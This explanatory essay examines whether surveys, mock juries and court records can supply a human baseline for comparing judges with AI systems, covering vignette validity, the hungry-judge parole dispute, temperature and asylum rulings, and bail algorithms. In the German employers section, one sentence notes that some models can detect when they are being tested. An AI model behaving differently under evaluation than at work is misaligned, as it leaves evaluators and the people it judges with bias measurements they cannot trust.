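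The best format almost exactly reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants. The single-paragraph format, which looked most like the real leaflet, showed no clear penalty for any nationality. It is also probably the most common format in social science.

Hainmueller and colleagues think people paid more attention when they saw applicants in pairs. Participants who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the task. Fewer of them also accepted everyone, though this may be partly because they had twice as many applicants to judge.

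Inattention doesn't seem to fully explain why the single-paragraph format failed. When applicants were shown in pairs in a table, 44% of participants rejected at least one, compared with 28% for the single paragraph. If participants who rejected someone were equally hard on Turkish applicants in both formats, the single paragraph should still have shown about 28/44 of the paired table's penalty, or 11 points. The wish to look fair may account for some of the rest, because rejecting a lone Turkish applicant looks prejudiced, whereas a participant who prefers one of two applicants can point to several differences between them.

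Even the best survey format predicted that voters would reject 21% of the real applicants, when they had rejected 37%. So a survey can measure the effect of nationality well and still be far off on the overall rejection rate.

This was also an easy test for a survey, because the real decision was much like a vignette. Voters read a few lines about a stranger and ticked a box, with no witnesses, deliberation or written reasons. That is closer to the work of an official who decides visa applications from a form than to the work of a trial judge.

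### German employers

Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, tested whether employers behave in a survey as they do at work. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications for real apprenticeships in Germany, under either German or Turkish names. Eight weeks later, in an online survey, they asked the same employers to judge eight invented applicants, each with a cover letter, CV and school certificate. The employers knew that these applicants were invented but did not know about the earlier application. Of the employers, 480 (16%) completed the survey.

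Applicants with Turkish names were 7 percentage points less likely to get an invitation in the real test but only 0.1 points less likely in the survey, a transfer gap of about 7 points with a margin of error of 4.5 points. The overall invitation rates were close, at 54% in the real test and 59% in the survey. This is the reverse of the Swiss result, and it shows that a simulation can have a realistic overall approval rate and still fail to reproduce a bias.

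Forster and Neugebauer found that the survey also failed to match the real test on dropping out of university, which employers may openly consider. So the mismatch is probably not just a result of employers wanting to look fair because ethnic discrimination in hiring is illegal. Compared with applicants who had never gone to university, dropouts did 2.8 points better in the real test (a difference that could be due to chance) and 5 points worse in the survey. The survey matched the real test no better when the researchers looked only at employers who seemed less concerned with making a good impression, or only at those who spent longer on the survey.

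These checks don't rule out the possibility that employers wanted to look fair. The researchers measured that wish with six questions about the employers' character, such as whether they always stay objective in an argument. Someone can answer those honestly and still take care not to reject a Turkish applicant in front of a researcher. The result for university dropouts suggests that another factor was also involved. Inviting a real applicant takes up staff time, and Forster and Neugebauer suggest that surveys may predict decisions that take few resources better than those that take many.

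Forster and Neugebauer cite two other studies in which survey responses did not match real hiring. In one, employers said in a telephone survey that they were open to hiring people with criminal records but did not act that way when such people applied. The other found ethnic discrimination in real hiring but not among members of an online survey panel.

Mistakes like these could reverse a comparison with an AI. Suppose a screening system favours German names by 3 points. It looks about 3 points more biased than employers in the survey, but it is 4 points less biased than employers handling real applications. This assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as at work, which is uncertain because some models can detect when they are being tested.

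The evidence from doctors is more encouraging. In 2000, John Peabody and colleagues compared doctors' answers to written cases with their treatment of actors who came to their clinics posing as patients. The doctors took about 71% of the recommended steps on paper and 76% with the actors. But the researchers were measuring competence, which doctors are willing to show in either setting, so the close match doesn't show that a written case would reveal whether a doctor treats poor patients worse.

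Judges are more like the employers than like the Swiss voters, because they have a legal duty to treat people equally and a professional reputation to protect. Voters in a secret ballot do not have to justify their choice to anyone. If judges show no racial bias in a vignette, that is therefore only weak evidence that they show none in court.

### Students and other mock jurors

Jury researchers have mostly worried about using students as mock jurors. Bornstein found 26 studies that compared student mock jurors with other adults, and the two groups reached different verdicts in only five. When verdicts differed, students were usually more lenient. Only two of the 26 studies found that the facts of the case affected students differently from other adults. This second comparison matters more for a baseline of bias, because a group can convict less often overall and still be just as biased against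 one kind of defendant.

In 2017, Bornstein and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies, which had 17,716 participants in total. Guilty verdicts and damages did not differ between students and other adults. Sentences and findings of liability did, but the differences were small or contradictory.

The evidence that students and other adults have similar biases is weaker than it looks from these numbers. If a study has 100 students and 100 other adults, the standard error for each group's bias is about 10 percentage points, so the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 28 points. If students were 20 points more biased, the study would probably not detect the difference.

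Larger studies sometimes find differences. McCabe and colleagues gave 138 students and 240 representative mock jurors a simulated hearing on whether to confine a sexually violent offender. The representative group was more punitive than the students and more persuaded by clinical experts, and its men and women differed more in their decisions.

A more basic problem is that these studies compare one simulation with another. Students and other adults could agree on an invented case and still both differ from jurors at a real trial. The Swiss researchers compared their university sample with real votes and found a poor match. The sample showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants but penalised Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8.

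The same limitation applies to Bornstein's evidence on how researchers present the trial. He found 11 studies that compared formats such as transcripts and videotapes, and the format affected verdicts in only three. The more realistic version produced more convictions in two of those and fewer in the third. This suggests videotape is often not worth the expense, but it doesn't show that either format matches a courtroom.

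### Real juries and the effect of deliberation

Cheryl Thomas, a law professor at University College London, came closer to real trial conditions by giving simulated cases to people on jury service. *Influencing law, policy and practice in jury trials in the UK*, a summary in REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that 797 jurors on 68 juries took part. According to the Ministry of Justice, which published the research in 2010, the juries sat at three Crown Courts in areas with different ethnic populations.

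Thomas kept the facts of the case the same and varied the race of the defendant and the victim. According to lecture slides from Gresham College (2022), she used a real case that had ended in a hung jury. At Blackfriars in London, almost every jury either failed to agree or acquitted by a majority, whatever the defendant's race. She then repeated the experiment with all-white juries in Nottingham and Winchester and found that they did not discriminate against ethnic minority defendants. Thomas (2015) concludes that much of the current thinking about race and juries is based on myth.

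Her participants were real jurors, which is rare, but there were few juries. If the 68 juries had been split equally between two versions of the case and half had convicted, the margin of error would have been 24 points. Hardly any jury at Blackfriars convicted anyone, which also limited how much the verdicts could differ. The private votes of the 797 jurors before deliberation are a more sensitive measure, for which the margin would be about 7 points under the same assumptions. beSpacific's *British Ministry of Justice Study* reports that the London study found differences related to race among some individual jurors, even though the juries' verdicts did not discriminate.

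Deliberation can make a bias larger or smaller, depending on the case and the voting rule. Suppose that each of 12 jurors independently has a 50% chance of favouring conviction for a white defendant and a 55% chance for a black defendant. If seven initial votes are enough to convict, juries convict the white defendant 39% of the time and the black defendant 53% of the time, so a 5-point bias among jurors becomes a 14-point bias among juries. If ten are needed, the rates are 2% and 4%. When the evidence is strong and the jurors' chances are 90% and 95%, practically every jury using the seven-vote rule convicts either defendant.

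This calculation ignores the fact that real jurors change each other's minds. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, found 206 studies of deliberating juries, real or mock. But much mock-juror research records only individual verdicts, which can't simply be treated as jury verdicts.

Engel describes an experiment in which panels made fewer mistakes than individuals. Counting the members' votes was enough to reduce error, and discussion introduced no new bias. Participants who had deliberated also did better when they later decided cases alone. A baseline for a court where judges sit in threes should therefore come from panels of three, or at least from individual answers combined using that court's voting rule.

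### Verdicts without consequences

Even a real juror who hears a simulated case knows that the defendant will not go to prison. In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court discounted experiments suggesting that juries in death-penalty cases were prone to convict, partly because the participants were not sworn jurors deciding a real defendant's fate.

Researchers can't ethically tell real jurors that their verdict won't count, so there are few direct tests. Bornstein and McCabe found only five, all from 1974 to 1986.

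In the most realistic study, Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel had extra juries sit through ten criminal trials in Illinois. Each trial had its real jury, a second jury chosen at random and a third made up of people whom the lawyers had rejected. All three heard the whole trial and deliberated. The extra juries, which knew that their verdicts had no effect, tended to convict more often than the real ones. That could be because real jurors want stronger proof before they send someone to prison. But it could also be because the lawyers had helped to choose only the real juries, and ten trials is a very small sample.

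The other four experiments used students. In one, participants judged a student accused of stealing an exam. Those who believed the hearing was real convicted more often and remembered more of the evidence. In another, the researchers worked hard to convince some participants that the case was real, even planting a fake juror whom they excused for having read about the case. Verdicts were the same whether participants thought the case was real or hypothetical.

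A third student experiment concerned cheating on an exam that all the participants had taken. Participants who believed the case was real convicted more often, but only when the evidence was weak and they controlled the punishment. They may have wanted to make sure that nobody avoided an exam they had taken themselves. In the last experiment, believing the case was real did not change the overall verdicts, but it changed the effects of other factors.

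These results don't show whether mock jurors are too harsh or too lenient. They are even less informative about bias, because most of the comparisons concern overall conviction rates. If real consequences make jurors 10 percentage points less likely to convict any defendant, the gap in conviction rates between attractive and unattractive defendants stays the same. Testing whether bias differs between real and hypothetical cases would require varying an irrelevant fact in both and comparing the effects, which takes a much larger sample.

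### Direction and size

Holste and Spamann, who trust only fairly realistic experiments, also object to using experiments on irrelevant facts to infer how much the law influences judges. If a defendant's character explains a fifth of the variation in judges' decisions, the rest could come from the law or from the judges' politics, moods or views on punishment. Only an experiment that varies the law can separate these, and the few that exist have found that the law has a puzzlingly weak effect. For the same reason, an AI system that ignores a defendant's character isn't necessarily following the law.

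MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, defends less realistic experiments. He accepts that realism may change the size of an effect but sees little reason to expect real and mock jurors to reason in fundamentally different ways. Real jurors may try harder, for example, but mock jurors already find the task engaging and respond to the quality of the arguments. Real jurors may fear convicting an innocent person more, but they should also fear acquitting a guilty one more, so it isn't clear which way their verdicts would shift. MacCoun also points out that real trials have weaknesses as evidence, since researchers can rarely vary one fact and hold the rest constant. He recommends combining several imperfect methods.

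The Swiss and German studies support parts of both arguments. The poor results from the university sample support Holste and Spamann's insistence on testing the right people. But realistic materials did not guarantee success. The Swiss format closest to the leaflet missed the main bias, and so did the careful copies of job applications in Germany. So a realistic file may not be enough even with real judges, who know they are in an experiment.

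MacCoun's argument fits the Swiss citizens fairly well. Even the weaker formats mostly matched the direction of effects that were clearly different from zero in the real votes. The argument fits the German employers less well, because their bias against Turkish names disappeared in the simulation. Simulations can also create problems that real decisions don't have. Engel notes that people in experiments are inconsistent when they turn their view of a case into an amount of punitive damages, but that court data do not show the same effect.

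A clear bias in a simulation is therefore better evidence about real decisions than the absence of one, especially when participants would be ashamed of the bias. The judges who favoured the father with the forged visa probably do respond to sympathy in court, though the effect there may be much larger or smaller than 16 points. Sometimes the direction of the effect is enough to compare judges with an AI. If the AI shows no sympathy effect across many sets of materials, and judges at work show any at all, the AI is less biased in that respect. But if the AI's effect is 5 points, the comparison depends on whether the judges' effect in court is 2 points or 20, and the simulation alone can't show that.

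## Can court records show that judges react to irrelevant facts?

Simulations leave open how strongly an irrelevant fact affects judges at work. Court records contain thousands of real decisions by judges who did not know that anyone would study them. Researchers cannot change a detail in a real case, but sometimes chance changes one for them. An asylum hearing may fall on a hot day or a cool one, and a parole request may come up just before lunch or just after it. In a natural experiment, researchers treat such an accident like the coin toss in an ordinary experiment and compare the decisions on either side of it:

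observed difference = effect on the judges + difference between the cases.

The method works only if the last term is zero on average, so the accident must be unrelated to the cases that judges hear. More data does not help if this assumption is false. For example, if clerks list the strongest cases first thing in the morning, even a million records cannot separate the effect of the time of day from the effect of the clerks' ordering.

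### Parole decisions and meal breaks

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known natural experiment on judges, analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli parole judges made over 50 days. Most were on requests for parole, and the rest were on requests to change its terms or the conditions of imprisonment. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

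At the start of each session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions tires judges, who then take the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is. Granting a request did seem to take more work than refusing one. Approvals took 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2, and written approvals were nearly twice as long. The researchers could not tell whether food or rest revived the judges, because every break included a meal.

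They also argued that chance determined the order of cases. It depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and the lawyers waited in a room where they could not follow the hearings. The judges chose when to take a break, but did not know the details of the next case. Prisoners who appeared early and late in a session had similar records. Of the 16 parole board members the researchers surveyed, 15 said that the order of cases had nothing to do with the decisions.

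The fall to "nearly zero" partly results from how the researchers drew their graph. Only long sessions have a twelfth or thirteenth case, so the last points on the graph represent few rulings. In a supplement, Danziger and colleagues report that the drop is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 if the graph covers only the first 80% of cases in each session.

### Lawyers and scheduling

Within months, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard challenged the assumption that cases were heard in random order. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) describes the dispute. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people who worked at the hearings and learned that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last, and they won 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Lawyers with several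 clients may also have presented their strongest cases first.

Differences in legal representation can explain only part of the drop in approvals. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and none at the end did, the difference in success rates would lower the approval rate by only 20 percentage points. The rest of the drop would need another cause, such as lawyers putting their best cases first.

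The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. But they didn't report whether it had become smaller, and they had data on prisoners' home prisons for only five of the 50 days.

*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) showed that sensible scheduling could produce a similar pattern. Glöckner simulated a judge who never gets tired and hears 10,000 cases in random order. The judge grants 36% of them and, as in Israel, grants take longer than refusals. Each session lasts up to an hour. If the judge can see that the next case will not fit, perhaps because the file is thick, she takes her break first.

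With five minutes left in a session, the judge has time for only 12% of the cases she would grant but 46% of those she would refuse. The share of grants among the cases she can still hear is therefore

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) = 13%.

If a judge puts off cases until after a break, and most of them are cases she will grant, her approval rate drops before the break and jumps after it. Neither change comes from how she decides a case.

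Glöckner also found a problem that arises even if judges know nothing about the next case. Danziger and colleagues had left the last 5% of cases in each session off their graph to avoid relying on very small numbers. Long cases are more likely to run past the end of a session and are more often grants, so leaving out the final cases removes too many grants. In a simulation where each ruling was also slightly correlated with the one before, the omission produced a drop of about 15 points in the grant rate.

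Glöckner estimates that scheduling could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points. Scheduling does not easily explain why approvals were also high first thing in the morning, since judges would rarely have put off a case until the next day. His simulated sessions began with about 45% approvals instead of the observed 65%. Lawyers and scheduling together might account for most of the Israeli pattern, but their effects can't simply be added, because a judge may use the presence of a lawyer to guess how long a case will take.

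Other critics doubted the result because the effect was so large. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected people's minds that strongly, society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45. Twenty-three laboratories also tested the theory that making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, and found an average effect close to zero across 2,142 participants. This weakens the theory as an explanation for the Israeli pattern, but the pattern could still have another cause.

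### New data from the same parole boards

Two of the original researchers returned to the subject in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which uses 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008 in the same setting. Approvals fell from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% late in it. One reason the drop was smaller than in the original study may be that the researchers kept the last 5% of cases.

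After adjustment for the facts in the file and whether the prisoner had a lawyer, each later place in the session lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.6. At that rate, the tenth prisoner's chance would be about 12 points lower than the first prisoner's, with a plausible range of 7 to 18. That is a serious disadvantage, but less than a fifth of the 65-point drop that made the original study famous.

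The researchers checked 12 characteristics of the prisoners and their cases, and 11 were unrelated to the order in which the prisoners appeared. The exception was legal representation. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to have a lawyer, as Weinshall-Margel and Shapard had found. The decline remained when the researchers looked separately at prisoners with and without lawyers. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that scheduling was the main cause.

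The new study does not fully settle whether the order of cases was random. In 2011, the researchers wrote that the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when lawyers arrived. In 2025, they cited officials who said that the prison service set it at random, and they reported that only about 40% of prisoners had a lawyer. Both accounts could be partly true, but the method depends on the order being random. An independent team with access to the boards' schedules could check whether it was.

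### Runs of similar asylum decisions

Earlier decisions could also affect a judge who isn't tired. A person who has just seen a coin land on heads three times may feel that tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. A judge who has granted asylum several times in a row may expect the next claim to be weak. In a 2016 study of US asylum judges, Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant after granting asylum to the previous one. Engel cites the study as evidence that asylum judges underestimate how often runs of similar cases occur by chance.

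The objection that cases were not in random order is weaker here than for the parole study. Similar claims often arrive together, for example when many people flee the same war, so grants would tend to follow grants. This would hide the gambler's fallacy rather than create a false sign of it.

The Israeli judges, by contrast, were more likely to grant a request the more requests they had already granted that day. Meier and colleagues also mention a 2019 study by Ori Plonsky and others, in which asylum judges were less likely to grant the first claims of the day than later ones, the reverse of the parole pattern. There is therefore no general human figure for the effect of case order, and a baseline would have to come from the kind of court where the AI would work.

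### Outdoor temperature

Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian (2019) matched about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004 with the weather outside the courthouse. They estimated that each extra 10°F (5.6°C) lowered the chance of asylum by about 1.1 percentage points, or 6.55% of the average grant rate. The result was surprising because the courtrooms had climate control. Their estimate relied on the assumption that the weather was unrelated to the strength of the cases, which looked safe because judges don't control the weather and courts set hearing dates long in advance.

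In *Comment on “Temperature and Decisions”*, Spamann (2022) found errors in the original study's data. The immigration court in Arlington, Virginia, was matched with weather readings from Arlington, Texas. The researchers had averaged daytime temperature using Greenwich time instead of local time, and had lost every case from 2001 because of missing pollution readings. About 27% of the cases had no ruling because the applicants had withdrawn or abandoned their claims.

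The dates were also a problem because they recorded when a judge completed the case, often after the hearing. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, relays an example from Spamann. Some judges may dislike refusing applicants to their faces and put off writing the decision until a day when it is too hot to go out. Refusals would then cluster on hot days even if heat had never changed a judge's mind.

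The table shows how the estimate changed as researchers corrected the errors and added data. The intervals show the range of plausible effects under each analysis.

| Data | Outcome | Change for each extra 10°F (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 2000–2004 | Asylum granted | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Same years, errors corrected | Asylum granted | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
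| Same years, corrected by Heyes and Saberian, without Chinese applicants | Asylum granted | −0.97 | −1.92 to −0.03 |
| 1990–2019 | Asylum granted | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |
| US federal courts, 1992–2003 | Prison sentence imposed | +0.12 | −0.16 to 0.35 |
| California, 2012–2015 | Parole granted | −3.57 | −5.23 to −1.90 |
| California, 2016–2019 | Parole granted | −0.42 | −1.95 to 1.11 |

Heyes and Saberian accepted several of the corrections, but argued that researchers should leave out Chinese applicants, many of whom had applied under special rules for people fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion. Without them, the effect was almost as large as in the original paper. Roodman replied that if these rules had left judges little discretion, judges would have agreed more about Chinese applicants than about others, but they disagreed just as much. Leaving out Chinese applicants also made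 almost no difference to the estimate for 1990–2019.

Roodman added the later California data, using a method Heyes and Saberian had applied to the earlier years, and the effect on parole mostly disappeared. He concluded that the only viable explanation for the asylum finding is publication bias or some other process that favours striking results. Evans and Siminski (2020), in *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions*, had already applied similar methods to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales, and most of their estimates were close to zero with narrow margins of error.

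Heat may still matter in some courts. Roodman cites a study from Texas, where judges dismissed fewer cases and gave longer sentences on days above 90°F, and another from India, where convictions were more likely in hot weather. But the data on American asylum judges no longer support a baseline in which heat makes judges harsher.

### Choosing among many irrelevant events

Temperature is one of many irrelevant facts that researchers could have studied. Meier and colleagues list papers in which judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost or after terrorist attacks. In others, judges were more lenient on a defendant's birthday, or gave longer sentences to defendants whose first initial matched their own. Some of these effects may be real, but readers rarely learn how many other irrelevant facts researchers tested.

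Suppose researchers test 100 irrelevant events, of which ten really affect judges. If their data can detect half of the real effects, they find five. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, they also get about 4.5 false alarms from the other 90 events. If journals publish only these nine or ten significant results, nearly half of the published effects are not real.

Researchers can also choose among several outcomes once they have picked an event. One study reported that US federal judges punish more harshly on "sleepy Mondays", just after the clocks go forward. The American Judges Association's *Forget About Getting Proper Sleep; You Will Not Hurt Anyone?* (2017) reproduces the summary of a critical reply by Spamann, who objects that harshness has at least two dimensions and the finding concerns only one. A harsh judge can send more people to prison or give longer sentences,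 for example, and a researcher who can choose the measure afterwards has two chances of finding an effect.

Selection also exaggerates real effects, as it does in small experiments with judges. Glöckner cites a large project that repeated published psychology experiments and found effects that averaged about half the original size. The original temperature paper appeared in *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*. Evans and Siminski published their null results in *Series of Unsurprising Results in Economics*, a journal that far fewer people are likely to read.

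For a human baseline, an estimate from later or larger data is therefore better than the one that first attracted attention. It also helps if researchers publish their plan before seeing the results, but Roodman found no such plan for any of the papers in the temperature dispute.

Evidence that judges' personal characteristics affect their decisions has held up better than evidence that hunger or the weather does. Chatziathanasiou, who rejects the hungry-judge effect entirely, describes research on how ideology and background influence judges in top courts as well developed and robust. Much of it concerns the US Supreme Court, so it is weaker evidence about trial judges. Engel describes a natural experiment at the World Trade Organization, whose appeal body assigned members to cases at random, so researchers did not have to argue that the assignments were due to chance. Members tended to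 favour their own country, although Americans mainly drove the overall result.

### Hungry judges and AI systems

Chatziathanasiou found the hungry judge effect cited in scholarly articles, policy papers and opinion pieces about AI in law. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, answered worries about biased algorithms by saying that hunger and football results affect judges' decisions. If parole approvals really fell from 65% to zero before lunch, almost any automated system would look like an improvement. Chatziathanasiou warns that if a parliament gave parole decisions to an algorithm for this reason, it would take on new risks without fixing an existing problem.

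An exaggerated baseline can reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose an AI system's approval rate falls by 15 percentage points between the start and end of a batch of parole files. The AI looks far more consistent than judges if the baseline is a 65-point drop, but slightly less consistent if the baseline is the 12-point drop from the newer Israeli data.

Sensitivity to case order is a flaw that an AI system could share with judges, depending on how its operator sets it up. If a language model receives each file in a new session, its input contains no earlier decisions, so order has no effect. If it handles a whole batch in one conversation, its earlier decisions stay in its input and could influence later ones. Researchers can easily test for this by giving the model the same 30 files in hundreds of random orders and comparing its approval rates at each position. They would know the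 order was random because they had shuffled the files themselves.

Hunger, lack of sleep and a lost football match have no counterpart in an AI system, so comparing judges with AI on these factors can only favour the AI or end in a draw. A fair comparison would also include irrelevant features that mainly affect models, such as small changes in the wording of a prompt.

An AI system can still inherit the effects of human tiredness from its training data. Suppose tired judges do refuse more requests, and a developer trains a parole tool on their rulings. If the records leave out the time of day, the tool can't learn to refuse people before lunch, but it will learn the judges' average severity and apply it to everyone. Worse, it could treat the lack of a lawyer as a reason to keep someone in prison, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last, when the judges were most tired.

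## Can court records show whether judges err more than an algorithm?

Studies of hot days and meal breaks can show that irrelevant factors influence judges, but not how often judges get a case wrong. To measure that, researchers need decisions that later events can prove right or wrong, and bail decisions come closest. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Much of that decision is a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released. Laws differ on which of these risks count. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) cites a New York statute that focuses on missing court, while Arizona and Iowa tell judges to consider both risks.

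An algorithm can make the same kind of prediction as a judge from the same records, but it is difficult to count which makes more mistakes because half of the mistakes can't be observed.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Court records show how a defendant behaved after release only if a judge released him, which is known as the selective labels problem. In the invented example below, a judge has decided 100 bail cases and an algorithm has made a recommendation in each. The judge released 70 people, and the algorithm also recommended releasing 70, but they were not all the same people.

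| | Algorithm would release | Algorithm would jail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 60 people, 9 missed court | 10 people, 5 missed court |
| Judge jailed | 10 people, outcome unknown | 20 people, outcome unknown |

Of the 70 people the judge released, 14 missed court. The algorithm would have released the 60 people in the first cell, 9 of whom missed court, and ten people the judge jailed. Its total could be anywhere from 9, which is better than the judge's, to 19, which is worse, depending on how many of those ten would have missed court.

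The comparison depends on how many of the ten would have missed court if released. If they had missed it at the 15% rate of released people with similar records in the first cell, the algorithm's total would be 10.5, a quarter lower than the judge's. If half of them would have missed court, the algorithm has no advantage. The rate could be that high because the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that nobody recorded, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

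The same problem arises in lending. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working for a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the AI was stricter than the loan officers, repayment records showed which of them was right. Where the AI was more lenient, the officers had made no loan, so there was no repayment record to check.

### Judges with other aims

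Counting missed court dates also assumes that preventing them was the judge's only aim. Suppose a judge releases a single mother with a 30% risk of missing court and jails a childless man with a 25% risk. An algorithm scored only on missed court dates would do better by jailing the mother and releasing the man. Yet the judge may have predicted both risks perfectly and decided that jailing the mother would do more harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is worse in sentencing than in bail, because judges also consider punishment and deterrence in sentencing, while the law allows fewer aims in bail.

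### The New York simulation

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using bail records from New York City. The law there limited what judges should consider, which reduced the omitted payoff problem. To deal with selective labels, the researchers relied on the quasi-random assignment of cases to judges, which gave lenient and strict judges similar groups of defendants.

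This allows one comparison without guesswork. Imagine that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, 20 of whom miss court, and a strict judge releases 70, of whom 15 miss court. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and have the algorithm choose 20 of them to jail. If 10 of those 20 had missed court, the algorithm would release 70 defendants, as the strict judge did, but 10 would miss court instead of 15.

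That comparison can test the algorithm only on people whom lenient judges released. To simulate letting the algorithm make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, using the records of similar defendants assigned to more lenient judges. For defendants whom every judge would have jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about how much the unrecorded facts mattered.

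In the simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. A court could not have both reductions in full. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the algorithm could also reduce racial disparities while achieving these gains, and the gains remained when the researchers allowed for judges who cared about defendants' jobs or marriages.

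The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed extra people from every level of risk, rather than just the next riskiest group. The current charge seemed to distract the judges, who tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and jail low-risk people facing a serious one.

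Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting crime, and its decisions reduced crime more than the judges' own did. The model copies the judges' usual approach but not their departures from it. If those departures had mostly reflected useful facts seen in the courtroom, removing them would have made the decisions worse.

### Facts missing from the data

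A judge can still look wrong in an individual case because the researcher's data are incomplete. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examined bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, and compared surprising ones with the judges' written justifications. Some were surprising because of errors on the forms. In others, the judge knew about the defendant's history outside the county, which the local records left out. The rest depended on details the database did not contain, such as how violent an assault had been.

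Some judges seem to use such details well and others badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges outperformed the algorithm they were free to overrule. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. An algorithm could therefore do better than a court's average judge but worse than its best few.

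### What weaker assumptions can prove

Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about what judges wanted and how jailed defendants would have behaved. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), Ashesh Rambachan used the same New York data but asked only whether any reasonable set of aims, combined with accurate predictions, could explain a judge's decisions.

A hypothetical example shows how the test works. A judge releases half of the defendants with minor charges and long records, and 48% of those released miss court. The judge also releases 50 of every 100 defendants with serious charges and clean records, and 10 of those 50 miss court. Nobody knows how many of the 50 jailed defendants would have missed court, but a more lenient colleague releases 90 of every 100 such defendants, and 18 of them miss court. Even if the colleague's other ten would all have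 missed court, the total would be 28 in 100. The first judge's 50 jailed defendants therefore include at most 28 − 10 = 18 who would have missed court, or 36%, which is lower than the 48% among the released defendants with minor charges and long records.

So the judge frees people whose average risk is 48% and jails people whose average risk is at most 36%. A judge who predicted accurately would jail everyone above some level of risk and release everyone below it, so the people jailed would be riskier on average than the people released. This is true whether the cut-off is strict or lenient, and even if the judge relies on facts nobody else can see. The only other explanation is that the judge minds a missed court date less when the charge is minor. Rambachan therefore has to assume that some recorded facts affect a defendant's risk but not how much the judge minds a mistake.

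He estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The other judges may also predict badly, since the test detects only mistakes that none of the permitted aims could explain. The figure does not show what share of any judge's decisions was wrong.

Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges with an algorithm. The algorithm improved on the judges when it took over only the decisions where they made systematic mistakes. When it took over all decisions, whether it improved on them depended on how bad one considers needless jailing compared with missed court dates. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that crime would fall by 24.7%, but it relies on fewer assumptions.

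### Measuring racial bias

The simplest measure of racial bias in bail is the gap between the release rates of white and Black defendants, but it can mislead because the two groups may differ in their risk of misconduct. Controlling for recorded facts helps only if the records contain everything relevant that the judge saw.

Another common approach compares how often released defendants of each race go on to offend, but these average rates can mislead. The reasoning is that a judge who holds Black defendants to a stricter standard will release only the safest of them, so fewer of those released should offend. But a judge might release everyone with a risk below 40%. If 80% of the white defendants released have a 10% risk and 20% have a 30% risk, their average is 14%. If the Black defendants released are split evenly between those two risk levels, their average is 20%. The judge then appears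 to favour Black defendants, despite applying the same rule to everyone.

Economists therefore look at defendants on the margin, whom the judge only narrowly decided to release. In the example, these defendants have a 30% risk regardless of race. If the marginal white defendants had a 30% risk and the marginal Black defendants a 10% risk, the judge would be holding Black defendants to a stricter standard.

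Nobody records which defendants were marginal cases, so researchers infer this by comparing judges. If a lenient judge releases 90 defendants in 100 and 20 offend, and a strict judge releases 70 in 100 and 14 offend, then 6 of the extra 20 people offend, a marginal risk of 30%. This subtraction assumes that the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released.

*Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how badly this can fail, using an example from negligence judgments. Each judge hears cases against 600 negligent and 400 careful people. The most accurate judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful people liable, a total of 590. The least accurate finds 330 and 180 liable, a total of 510. The most accurate judge therefore looks stricter by 80 people. Subtracting one judge's results from the other's implies that those 80 people included 240 negligent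 ones, which is impossible. The judges differ in skill as well as strictness, and their overall rates do not show how much of the gap comes from each.

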